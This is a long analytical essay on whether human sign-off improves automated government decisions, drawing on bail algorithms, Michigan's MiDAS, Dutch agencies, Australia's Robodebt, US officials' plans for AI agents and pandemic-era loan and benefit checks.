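*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real bail hearings, in which judges can override an algorithm's recommendation about a defendant awaiting trial. The data cover one US city from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the three economists developed quasi-experimental methods, which use accidental differences between cases in place of a designed experiment.

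"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion," a study of bail decisions, found that 90 percent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that could identify those judges in advance would do best to let only them override, but giving every judge the same discretion will lower accuracy on average.

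The tool that human reviewers failed to beat was probably not very sophisticated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in use rely on older statistical formulas. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a guess and 1 is perfect. Even so, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the wider evidence comparing people with algorithms mixed, and think little is known about when overrides help. Judges may also weigh deterrence or punishment, and a study of predictive accuracy will count some of those decisions as mistakes.

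Recommendations can also change what officials are willing to do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

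Some agencies make it harder for reviewers to disagree with the machine. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. A participant in the study suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and have to write a report for quality-assurance staff whenever they depart from its advice. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals is for AI to draft a ruling and a human referee to sign it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises the document and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim is to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee on that schedule has a strong incentive to agree, so the agency would be partly responsible for the low value of her review.

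### What MiDAS can and cannot show

Michigan's MiDAS system appears to show the opposite, that removing people from decisions can be disastrous. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used it to look for mismatches between what employers reported paying and what claimants reported earning. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the system counted a claimant who did not answer its questionnaire within 10 or 14 days as having committed intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The penalty could reach four times the amount overpaid, on top of repayment.

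Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that its computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 93 percent error rate that people usually quote should not be compared with the 44 percent, because it comes from a partial review. By December 2016 the agency had re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and overturned 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A University of Michigan (2024) explainer says only that the error rate "reached" 93 percent.

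In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The percentages therefore measure wrongful findings of fraud, which carried the heavy penalties, more than wrongly calculated benefits. They also exclude 4,955 cases that people had already resolved by appeal.

The 41-point gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of cases, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, a January 2017 statement from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, describes the second group as cases with staff involvement and contact with the claimant. Claimants who could be reached probably differed from those who never saw the questionnaire.

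The published figures also omit every case in which staff decided there was no fraud, because the agency re-examined only cases that ended in a penalty, so d cannot be calculated. Suppose the two groups had been identical, with 85 wrongful accusations in every 100. To bring the share of wrongful findings down to 44 percent, staff would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 people, or 86 percent, and none of the guilty. The figures would also fit if staff cleared nobody and the whole gap came from differences between the cases.

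The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the overall rates. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency had reversed 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and so concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, which resembled the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme. So about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points came from a bad rule that both the staff and the machine had applied.

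The court's account explains why human involvement often made so little difference. Staff could make fraud determinations themselves, but they used the same "logic trees" as the software, including the one that treated silence as fraud. Even a careful reviewer will repeat a machine's errors if she must apply its rules. In one case, an examiner opened the file, the plaintiff did not reply, and more than a year later the agency demanded $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. In another, an agency witness thought that an examiner had made the findings, although the system's records showed automatic changes within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

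A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so even this safer design made disagreement harder. But an examiner might have noticed that people were not receiving the questionnaires.

The agency had little financial reason to look for such errors. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Wrongful accusations brought in money until the courts and the federal government intervened. Even then, responsibility was hard to assign. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established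 law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

MiDAS is good evidence against automating a harsh rule without checking the results. It is much weaker evidence of how a benefits office would fare if it removed reviewers from an accurate system or added reviewers who had to follow the same harsh rule.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Even if reviewers often fail to improve decisions, people might still be entitled to have a human decide. European law gives them a qualified right of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks whether such a right is justified, focusing on governments that use machine learning to hand out benefits and impose coercion. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds none of the possible justifications adequate and proposes a right to better decisions,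 whether humans or machines make them.

The evidence on accuracy supports him. A right to a human decision would let a defendant insist on a bail judge who does worse than the algorithm, and if most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study are typical, many defendants who used that right would be worse off. Giving reasons and paying individual attention are also less distinctively human than they seem. An overworked official may send a standard letter after a glance at the file, while software can cite the specific document that led to a refusal.

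One reply is that error rates don't capture everything involved in a decision about a person. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. This objection is strongest where officials must judge character, need or remorse, and very weak where they check whether a form is complete. Green takes a similar middle position, accepting that a general right may be unwise but arguing that decisions requiring ethical and contextual analysis need human judgment.

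It is harder to dismiss the argument that claimants are owed reasons from someone who has considered their case. If a Nevada referee signs an AI-drafted ruling after five minutes, the claimant receives reasons, but they may not be the reasons of anyone who did so. She can't ask the referee to explain an argument that the referee never worked through. But this objection applies to hurried signatures as much as to full automation, so it supports a right to a careful human decision and gives little support to a rule that only requires a human signature.

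Others agree that the right to a human decision has failed, but want to replace it with other legal protections rather than better machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that it has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for legal mechanisms that foster human agency. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. This would give affected people some control without requiring an official to approve every case, but like any review on request, it would help only people who ask for it.

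Huq's alternative, a right to better decisions, is useful only if somebody can establish which decisions are better, and an agency can't learn its machine's error rate from the machine's own output. Michigan discovered how often its fraud findings were wrong only after it re-examined more than 62,000 cases. To show that its reviewers are no longer worth their cost, an agency will need people who can still judge at least a sample of cases independently, and it will need them again each time the software or the rules change.

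## How efficiency demands remove sign-off in stages

An agency saves money as soon as it lets go of reviewers who can still judge cases independently, long before it finds out how useful they were. Even so, few agencies would abolish sign-off all at once. They are more likely to hand tasks to the software one at a time, and a manager can justify most of these steps individually.

### One task at a time

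The table follows a permit office like the one in the café example as it hands over its work.

| What the software takes over | Who gains | The usual justification | The check that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications into easy and hard | Applicants with simple cases, who wait less | Officials still decide everything | An official's own first look at each file |
| Recommending a decision | Officials, who draft less | The official can always disagree | A judgment made before seeing the machine's answer |
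| Granting the easy permits | Applicants, who hear the same day | Nobody objects to a yes | Someone who thinks of neighbours and passers-by |
| Refusing routine applications | The agency's budget | Everyone gets the same rules, and can appeal | An official who must stand behind a refusal before it takes effect |
| Deciding the exceptions, so that people handle only appeals | The agency's budget again | Few people appeal, so the system must be working | Any human look at the cases of people who don't appeal |

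Agencies remove human sign-off from approvals before refusals because people whose applications are approved have no reason to complain. Refusals need fuller reasons and lead to appeals, so officials keep signing them off for longer. Once easy approvals no longer need sign-off, much of the remaining saving lies in refusals, because they take more work.

Each step can also make the next one look more attractive. Suppose that in the hypothetical licensing office, where an average review takes 12 minutes, four in five cases are easy approvals that take 8 minutes and the rest take 28. If the software grants the easy ones, it frees 53 percent of the reviewers' time, and the average human review now takes 28 minutes. The cost per reviewed case has more than doubled, although nobody is working more slowly, and a budget office that tracks this figure will see a reason to automate the rest. If the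 agency also cuts its 100 reviewers to the 47 it now needs, a small rise in hard cases will put them over capacity.

The line between easy and hard cases can move without a rule change. If the software grants a permit whenever its confidence score is above 95 percent, someone can lower the threshold to 90 percent in a settings menu. People can also stay in the process after losing the power to change its result. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes an Australian care-assessment tool whose answer the human assessor cannot override, and a planned disability support system in which a reviewer could only order another assessment by the same program.

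### From caseworkers to screens to systems

Two Dutch agencies removed most human sign-off in stages, decades before generative AI. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how each changed. In a street-level bureaucracy, caseworkers deal with citizens directly and have real discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through a computer that guides or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles individual cases, and the software's designers matter most.

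Officials in the Dutch student grants department once judged each applicant personally. They sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and their superiors had to sign off on their decisions. The officials could also be arbitrary. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education.

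In the mid-1960s the department began to use computers to store information and print decisions. Automating this last step standardised the earlier ones, because printing required standard wording, which required fixed categories of case, and these determined which facts the department had to collect. Growing numbers of applicants added to the pressure. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision.

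A 1986 law set out in detail how to assess students' applications, and a new agency employed form processors in place of the old officers. The processors typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided each case and printed the letter. A person considered an application only if the student formally objected. The signature had already become a formality by the time it was removed, so removing it would have looked like a small change.

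Students complained in large numbers about the new arrangement, and staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Around 1996 the agency reorganised again, but it did not bring the caseworkers back. Students increasingly entered their own data, which gradually made the form processors unnecessary too.

Traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning. If the driver received a ticket and did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case afresh, and sometimes a judge did too. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large computer system. From then on, a camera usually recorded the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a collection agency's computer sent out the fine. The first official to consider the circumstances was the prosecutor who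 handled an appeal, and appeals were rare. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

These changes had benefits. An automated decision doesn't depend on whether an official saw someone arrive by car or found a driver charming. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily. If this is true more generally, a partly automated agency may do worse than one that automates nothing or everything, which gives reformers a respectable argument for removing the remaining officials from the process.

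Full automation did not remove discretion either, because the designers had to interpret the law to write the software. An administrative court rejected their reading of the rules on students' travel expenses. A misreading built into the software affects every student, rather than only the cases one caseworker handles.

Bovens and Zouridis think agencies are most likely to change in this way if the law has an if/then form and a central organisation handles very many similar cases. Lawyers and system designers also need the backing of efficiency-minded managers. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Their evidence comes mainly from two cases and includes no figures for the money saved, so it shows the order of events better than the motive. They call the change "insidious" because politicians approved the new rules and paid for the computers but never openly debated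 whether officials should stop deciding cases.

### Robodebt: the savings target

The motive is much better documented in Australia. Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, went straight to decisions against people because those would bring in money. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, gave the fullest account, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) contains its overview chapter.

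The government that took office in September 2013 made budget control and debt reduction its second policy priority. Employees of the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits system, devised the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved its development in February 2015. The government included the scheme in a budget package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from the scheme.

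The department had long compared benefit recipients' declared income with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific payment records. The department could claim a debt only after this review.

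Under Robodebt, the department sent the person a letter telling her to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not respond, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread her earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. Whenever the resulting fortnightly income was too high for the benefit she had received, the system recorded a debt, and the department could add a 10 percent penalty. According to the commission, the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side.

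A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the system calculates a debt of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 before the penalty. She actually owes nothing, because the law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight.

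A compliance officer with the student's payslips would have seen this quickly. The new process left her to prove what she had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could have expected to claim debts from most people without hearing from them.

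### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release, the last part of which covered about 1,000 people, to sending 20,000 notices a week. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 files a year. The new system sent notices at roughly fifty times that rate, but it left the investigating to the people who received them. In a 2017 report covered in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, found that the project had moved complex fact-finding from the department to the individual. The department could count this as an efficiency only because claimants' time did not appear in its budget.

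By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. Newspapers ran many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard about them from a debt collector.

The expected savings were also based on a mistake. The plan treated 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years as a large store of uncollected debt, but a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment. Officers had also already examined the most promising 20,000 or so files from each year, and the commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money. The department could have estimated how much debt remained before building the system by manually checking a few hundred of the other files at random. The online platform then worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal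 with enquiries.

### Why appeals did not stop it

People could challenge a Robodebt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Some tribunal members set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases as directed but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants could not easily learn of them.

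Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice concluded that the practice was not permissible, but the advice was never finalized. The government backed down only in November 2019, as it was about to settle a Federal Court case.

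The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. These sums probably overlap, since an earlier estimate in *Accountability and justice* included the repayments in its total of A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The illegal debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the commission was confident that there had been other such tragedies. The scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion but cost the government about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

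### How much of the harm came from removing people

The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Information Age quotes the commission's finding that the decision to automate and remove human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did". Robodebt is stronger evidence for human involvement than Michigan's MiDAS, where staff applied the same bad rules as the software. Australian compliance officers had the power to obtain the missing facts, and they had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

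But the same evidence suggests that requiring a signature alone would have prevented few of the debts. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and staff still relied on the tax-office figures if people did not respond. An official who had to approve each debt based on averaged income would presumably have approved it. Officials had already chosen this unlawful method before automation allowed the department to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people.

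Robodebt did not use advanced AI. The commission described a "system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions until a person changed them, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The system was rigid, but its error could be stated in one sentence and a court could rule on it. A language model that misjudged incomes in varying ways would be harder to challenge as a whole. The commission warned that more sophisticated systems could have "even more disastrous effects", partly because their failures would be harder to understand.

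Even after such findings, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) did not call for an official to approve every automated decision. Its 57 recommendations include a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, rules and algorithms that outside experts can examine, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The commission also recommended that the agency consult frontline staff while it designs new programs. Consulting them might have helped most in this case, since they knew how irregular claimants' earnings were.

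### What American officials want, and what they have

The American officials who called for fewer humans in the loop in 2026 were describing what they intended to do. Ankur Saini's main example was the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, part of the Transportation Department, which handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers. According to FedScoop, the agency suspects that many fraudulent carriers escape its checks. Saini wants AI agents to start asking carriers for documents.

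Saini's argument is mostly about coverage. If officials cannot check most carriers, an agent that requests documents adds a check where there was none, which is a better reason than the one behind Robodebt. Such requests can still do harm, even if they seem harmless. Robodebt's letters were also requests for information, and people were harmed when they failed to answer. Much will depend on what Saini's agents are allowed to do when a carrier doesn't reply. If they can only pass its name to an inspector, an official still decides whether to penalize it. If they can suspend it automatically, it would be penalized without an official making that decision.

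Saini also said that companies were already offloading such work and that "evolution is going to happen whether we like it or not." Companies' choices are weak evidence about what an agency should do, and he acknowledged that the federal government must meet a standard of proof and explain its decisions. Under his department's policy, a human still checks its most formal decisions.

Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department made a more direct budget argument. He called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts and said the tools would have to "do the work, and then report back to us." Will reports that Rojas manages IT programs and security, and the safeguards he listed come from that field. He wants minimal privileges for the agents, an analysis of the department's networks, and a buffer zone between those networks and the outside. These measures limit what a faulty or hijacked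 agent can reach, but they would not detect that an agent had wrongly refused a farm loan, because the refusal would be within its privileges.

Other officials disagreed. At the conference where Rojas spoke, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, after which "you are still responsible for the consequences". Tiffany Swygert, who helps run information technology at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, said in May that the agency would never replace humans because its work is too complex. Melody Bell of the Energy Department made a similar promise, and officials from the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement have been hesitant about AI agents.

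Some of these officials may disagree less than their words suggest. Swygert was talking about replacing people, but an agency could keep all its employees and still stop requiring them to approve each decision. Saini wanted to separate the benign decisions from the rest, not hand over whole jobs. Many of his critics might accept that if they trusted whoever decided which ones were benign.

The systems agencies already have are more modest. The Energy Department's inventory includes an AI tool that speeds up emergency operations reports and does work that would otherwise need a large programming team. It provides information about incidents, so it saves labour without replacing an official's approval.

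### Supervising decisions instead of making them

*The Agentic State*, a May 2025 white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin with Luukas Ilves as lead author, makes a more ambitious case for giving up sign-off. Conventional automation breaks down when a decision needs judgment or when the facts are in scanned letters and handwritten notes. The paper argues that AI agents can read such material and understand what a policy is meant to achieve. Officials could therefore set measurable targets, let the agents handle routine cases, and spend their own time on exceptions, high-value decisions and improving the targets. The paper also argues for letting agents act at machine speed in emergencies.

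If this is right, automation no longer needs laws with an if/then form, which was one of the conditions in the Dutch cases. Bovens and Zouridis thought automation would spread most easily under such laws, leaving decisions that weigh competing interests relatively protected. Agents that can interpret a vague standard would remove much of that protection. However, the paper relies on early private-sector results, and by its own account even the most digitally advanced governments are only beginning to experiment.

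One of the white paper's examples is an agent that processes routine benefit claims with over 97 percent accuracy and explains its decisions in plain language. With the invented figures from the break-even rule, human review at 97 percent accuracy would be worth $4.60 a case and would cost $12, so dropping it, as the white paper proposes, would be justified. But an office with 750,000 cases a year would still make 22,500 wrong decisions, and it would need an independent way to check that the accuracy was really 97 percent.

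Another example is an agent that has to grant nine out of ten building permits within ten days and still apply the zoning and climate rules strictly. The agency can measure speed every day, but it may not discover a breach of the rules until someone inspects the building, if anyone does. Software that adjusts its approach to meet its targets is likely to favour speed, because the feedback comes sooner.

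According to the paper, fully logged decisions should reduce corruption because officials would have fewer chances to sell favours. This is plausible where officials take bribes, and it is an argument for removing human discretion even when the machine is no more accurate. But logs help only if somebody outside the agency reads them.

*The Agentic State* also asks when a human in the loop becomes "unnecessary overhead", and whether some fields should have to justify insisting on human review. This would shift the burden of proof from agencies that want to remove a check to its defenders, who would have to show that it works. That demand is fair given the evidence on how badly many reviewers perform, but less fair if the agency has never collected the data that would show whether the check works.

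The paper leaves open whether the "right to a human" should be absolute or come with a longer wait or a cost, so that overuse does not make automated systems unworkable. A charge has some merit, because AI can write appeals as easily as applications, and free appeals could overwhelm the few officials left.

But a fee also deters valid appeals. Suppose software wrongly refuses a woman a $200 payment, and she thinks she has a one in four chance of winning an appeal. On average the appeal is worth $50 to her, so a $60 fee will stop her even though she is right. Someone who has lost $20,000 would pay it without much thought. If the agency refunded the fee to people who win, her expected cost would drop to $45 and appealing would be just worthwhile. A longer wait is hardest on people who need the money for rent. Either measure would also reduce the number of appeals, and an agency that treats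 few appeals as proof of accuracy could mistake that drop for good performance.

### How users relax approval with experience

Measurements of how people move from approving an AI's actions to supervising them come mainly from programmers. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch this off. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The same newsletter reports that users approve about 93 percent of the permission requests they see. That need not mean they are careless, since most requests may be harmless.

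Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They seem to have replaced advance approval with supervision, much as the white paper recommends for civil servants. Anthropic describes the trend as "a steady accumulation of trust" (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026), but cautions that some users may simply be changing the default because they prefer more independence. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it, which would leave the more trusting ones among the experienced users. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the favourable interpretation.

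The trend makes it likely that officials who work with dependable agents will also tire of approving every step, but they may not watch the agents as closely as programmers do. A programmer usually has reason to keep watching because the agent's mistakes affect her own work, and she typically follows a single task that lasts less than a minute. A civil servant who supervises thousands of benefit decisions a day sees totals on a dashboard, where a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one.

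## What emergencies do to approval steps

Budget pressure usually weakens approval steps over years, as it did in the Dutch student grants department. An emergency can do the same in weeks because four things change at once. Delay does more harm. A café owner who gets his pavement permit a month late loses some trade, but one whose café the government has just closed may need a loan before the rent is due. Far more people apply, often while staff are ill or working from home. Colleagues, lawyers and legislators who would normally object to skipping a check keep quiet, because objecting looks like holding up help. And emergency laws let agencies waive procedures that would otherwise take months to change.

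Under the break-even rule for human review, the more harm delay does, the weaker the case for keeping the reviewer. But emergencies also attract fraud and produce unfamiliar cases, so the AI makes more mistakes and a competent reviewer is more useful. Because officials feel the effects of delay the same day, while errors tend to surface months later in an audit, an agency can easily drop a check when it is most useful.

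### Surges and fast events

In a surge, such as a wave of benefit claims, there are too few officials to decide all the cases soon enough. Other emergencies move too fast for an official to decide even one case in time. A denial-of-service attack, for example, floods a website with traffic until it stops working, and a defence that waits for someone's approval starts too late.

An agency facing a surge of applications can hire staff, shorten the form, or pay small sums at once and check the larger ones properly. In a fast event such as a cyber attack, extra staff don't help, and officials can only decide beforehand what the software may do by itself. A good argument for machine speed against cyber attacks therefore doesn't apply to lending, because small businesses in 2020 needed money within days or weeks, not seconds.

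### The Small Business Administration's pandemic loans

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) lends to businesses after disasters. Before the pandemic it received about 65,000 loan applications a year. On 31 March 2020 alone it received more than 680,000, and by the end of July it had over 14 million, about 215 years' worth at the old rate. These figures come from *Inspection of Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response* (2020), by SBA's independent Office of Inspector General. By the end of July SBA had approved 3.2 million pandemic loans worth $169.3 billion, compared with $66.7 billion in loans for all earlier disasters since its founding in 1953.

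Congress removed one check in the CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020. The act let SBA approve a loan based on a credit score and the applicant's own statements about the business. It also barred the agency from requiring tax transcripts, which show the income a business reported to the tax authority. SBA said these transcripts had historically been the strongest control in its disaster lending.

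The agency then dropped an approval step of its own. Its "Rule of Two" required at least two employees to approve each loan. For the pandemic loans, a subcontractor's software checked every application and sent those it classed as clean to SBA in batches of 25 to 50. A team lead then approved each batch whole, with little or no examination of individual loans. An SBA official told the inspectors that the software counted as the first reviewer and the team lead as the second. The Inspector General did not accept this, partly because the software could verify an applicant's bank account only about 60 percent of the time. The software could also class an application as clean even if the applicant was abroad or the phone number had no connection with the business.

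Other applications received a hurried human review. SBA expected loan officers to decide at least four an hour and team leads ten to twelve.

Some applicants exploited the gaps. The software verified a bank account when the application came in, but the applicant could change the account before the money went out. SBA approved 281,414 loans, worth $14.3 billion, where the final account differed from the original. Some of these changes corrected typing errors, but others looked deliberate. In one case, 22 applications for supposed farms in six states came from a single internet address. Thirteen of them listed separate bank accounts and nearly identical finances, and before payment the accounts were changed to ones at three other banks. SBA paid out $1.9 million.

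An employee who saw those 22 files together might have noticed the pattern, and SBA OIG thought people could spot trends that the software was not programmed to find. But a second approval from someone with six minutes to spend on it would not have stopped every bad loan. In another case, the software flagged 38 applications from one person as duplicates or possible fraud, but different loan officers handled some of them and at least two went through, for $384,600.

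### How much went to fraud, and how much time SBA saved

The fraud estimate from SBA's Inspector General, Ware, is more than five times the agency's own. Ware told a Senate committee that SBA had disbursed over $200 billion to potentially fraudulent recipients, at least 17 percent of the money in two programs. About $136 billion of this was in disaster loans and $64 billion in the Paycheck Protection Program, where private lenders approved loans that SBA guaranteed. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) put likely fraud at $36 billion, about 3 percent of the roughly $1.2 trillion in pandemic aid that the agency handled.

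Most of the gap seems to come from how suspicious a loan must look before it counts. The Inspector General counted loans that fit known patterns of fraud, and he acknowledged in 2020 that his office had not reviewed each one. SBA objected at the time that such patterns also catch honest borrowers. It said that accountants, law firms and similar helpers had filed the applications from the ten busiest internet addresses, and that taxi, ride-hailing and delivery drivers had submitted more than 82 percent of the applications with duplicate street addresses. These are fair objections, though SBA also had an obvious interest in a low number. *SBA OIG Urges SBA to Investigate $200 Billion of COVID-19 Fraud* (Coleman, 2025) reports that the Inspector General's office repeated its estimate in March 2025. Even the lower figure is more than half of what SBA had lent after all earlier disasters combined.

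In return, SBA got loans out in 49 days on average, although some took as long as 124. The law let applicants request a small advance grant, to be paid within three days. SBA met that deadline for about 1.3 million of 5.8 million grants and took 22 days on average. Part of the delay was unrelated to approval, since the application website crashed repeatedly in March and the money ran out in April.

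At the agency's own pace of 15 minutes per loan, reviewing all 3.2 million approved loans a second time would have taken 800,000 hours. That is about five weeks' full-time work for the roughly 3,700 people in SBA's disaster office in late April, or just over two weeks for the 9,100 it had by the end of July. If their time cost $60 an hour, the review would have cost $48 million and paid for itself by preventing about three dollars of fraud in every $10,000 lent. Reviewers would not have needed to be very good to achieve that. This estimate leaves out the harm to honest businesses of waiting longer, and the office had other work to do.

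### Universal Credit: pay first, check later

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had a smaller surge. The number of people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, rose from 2.9 million in February 2020 to 5.6 million in August, according to the UK Government's reply to a parliamentary committee. The department relaxed its usual verification of claims through what it called "Trust and Protect" easements (rightsnet, 2021). This helped to keep the normal wait of about five weeks for a first payment from growing, but did not shorten it.

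The department overpaid about 9 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2019–20 and 14.5 percent the following year. Across all benefits except the state pension, overpayments rose by £3.8 billion that year to £8.3 billion, and auditors attributed nearly all of the increase to Universal Credit, according to Civil Service World's *NAO sounds alarm over DWP's 'record high' fraud and error rates* (2021).

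DWP could re-check claims because it was still paying many of the claimants every month. In September 2021 its officials told Parliament that they were working through about 900,000 claims that had got through under the easements, and that 11 percent had something wrong with them, rightsnet reports. The National Audit Office (2023), which audits British government spending, found that DWP had overpaid claims from the height of the pandemic by 28.4 percent in 2020–21 and was still overpaying them by 21 percent two years later. Unlike the 11 percent, the 21 percent measures money rather than claims, and some overpayments arise because people's circumstances change after they claim. Even so, the overpayment rate would probably have been lower if the re-check had caught most of the errors.

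SBA had less chance to correct mistakes because it usually paid each loan once and in full. After that, it could only ask for the money back or send investigators. By October 2020, investigators had seized over $450 million from more than 15,000 fraudulent loans, a small fraction of either estimate of the losses.

### Which checks came back

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, is the best-known account of why emergency measures outlast emergencies. Higgs studied crises in the United States from the depression of the 1890s onward, including both world wars. He argued that in each one government grew suddenly and then shrank, but never quite to the size it would have been without the crisis. Part of the reason is that a crisis creates agencies and interest groups with a stake in the new powers. Higgs put more weight on ideology, since people who have lived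 with such powers come to think of them as normal.

Higgs's ratchet concerns powers that governments gain over the economy. It may work differently for waived approval steps, because waiving one removes a check on the government itself. If the ratchet does apply, we would expect that some of the checks waived in 2020 never fully returned.

| Check | When it went | When it came back | What brought it back |
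|---|---|---|---|
| Approving SBA loans individually | Spring 2020 | Largely on 10 August 2020 | The Inspector General briefed the agency's head |
| Resolving the software's fraud warnings before deciding | Spring 2020 | 10 August 2020 | The same briefing |
| Tax transcripts for SBA loans | March 2020 | About April 2021 | Congress lifted its ban in December 2020 |
| Normal verification of Universal Credit claims | Spring 2020 | DWP promised it in May 2021 | Auditors and a parliamentary committee |

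Most of the formal checks returned within about a year, which is evidence against a strong ratchet, in which checks dropped in an emergency never come back. But after Congress lifted the ban on requiring tax transcripts, SBA still took about four months to start requiring them again. It made 133,832 disbursements in that time, by SBA OIG's count.

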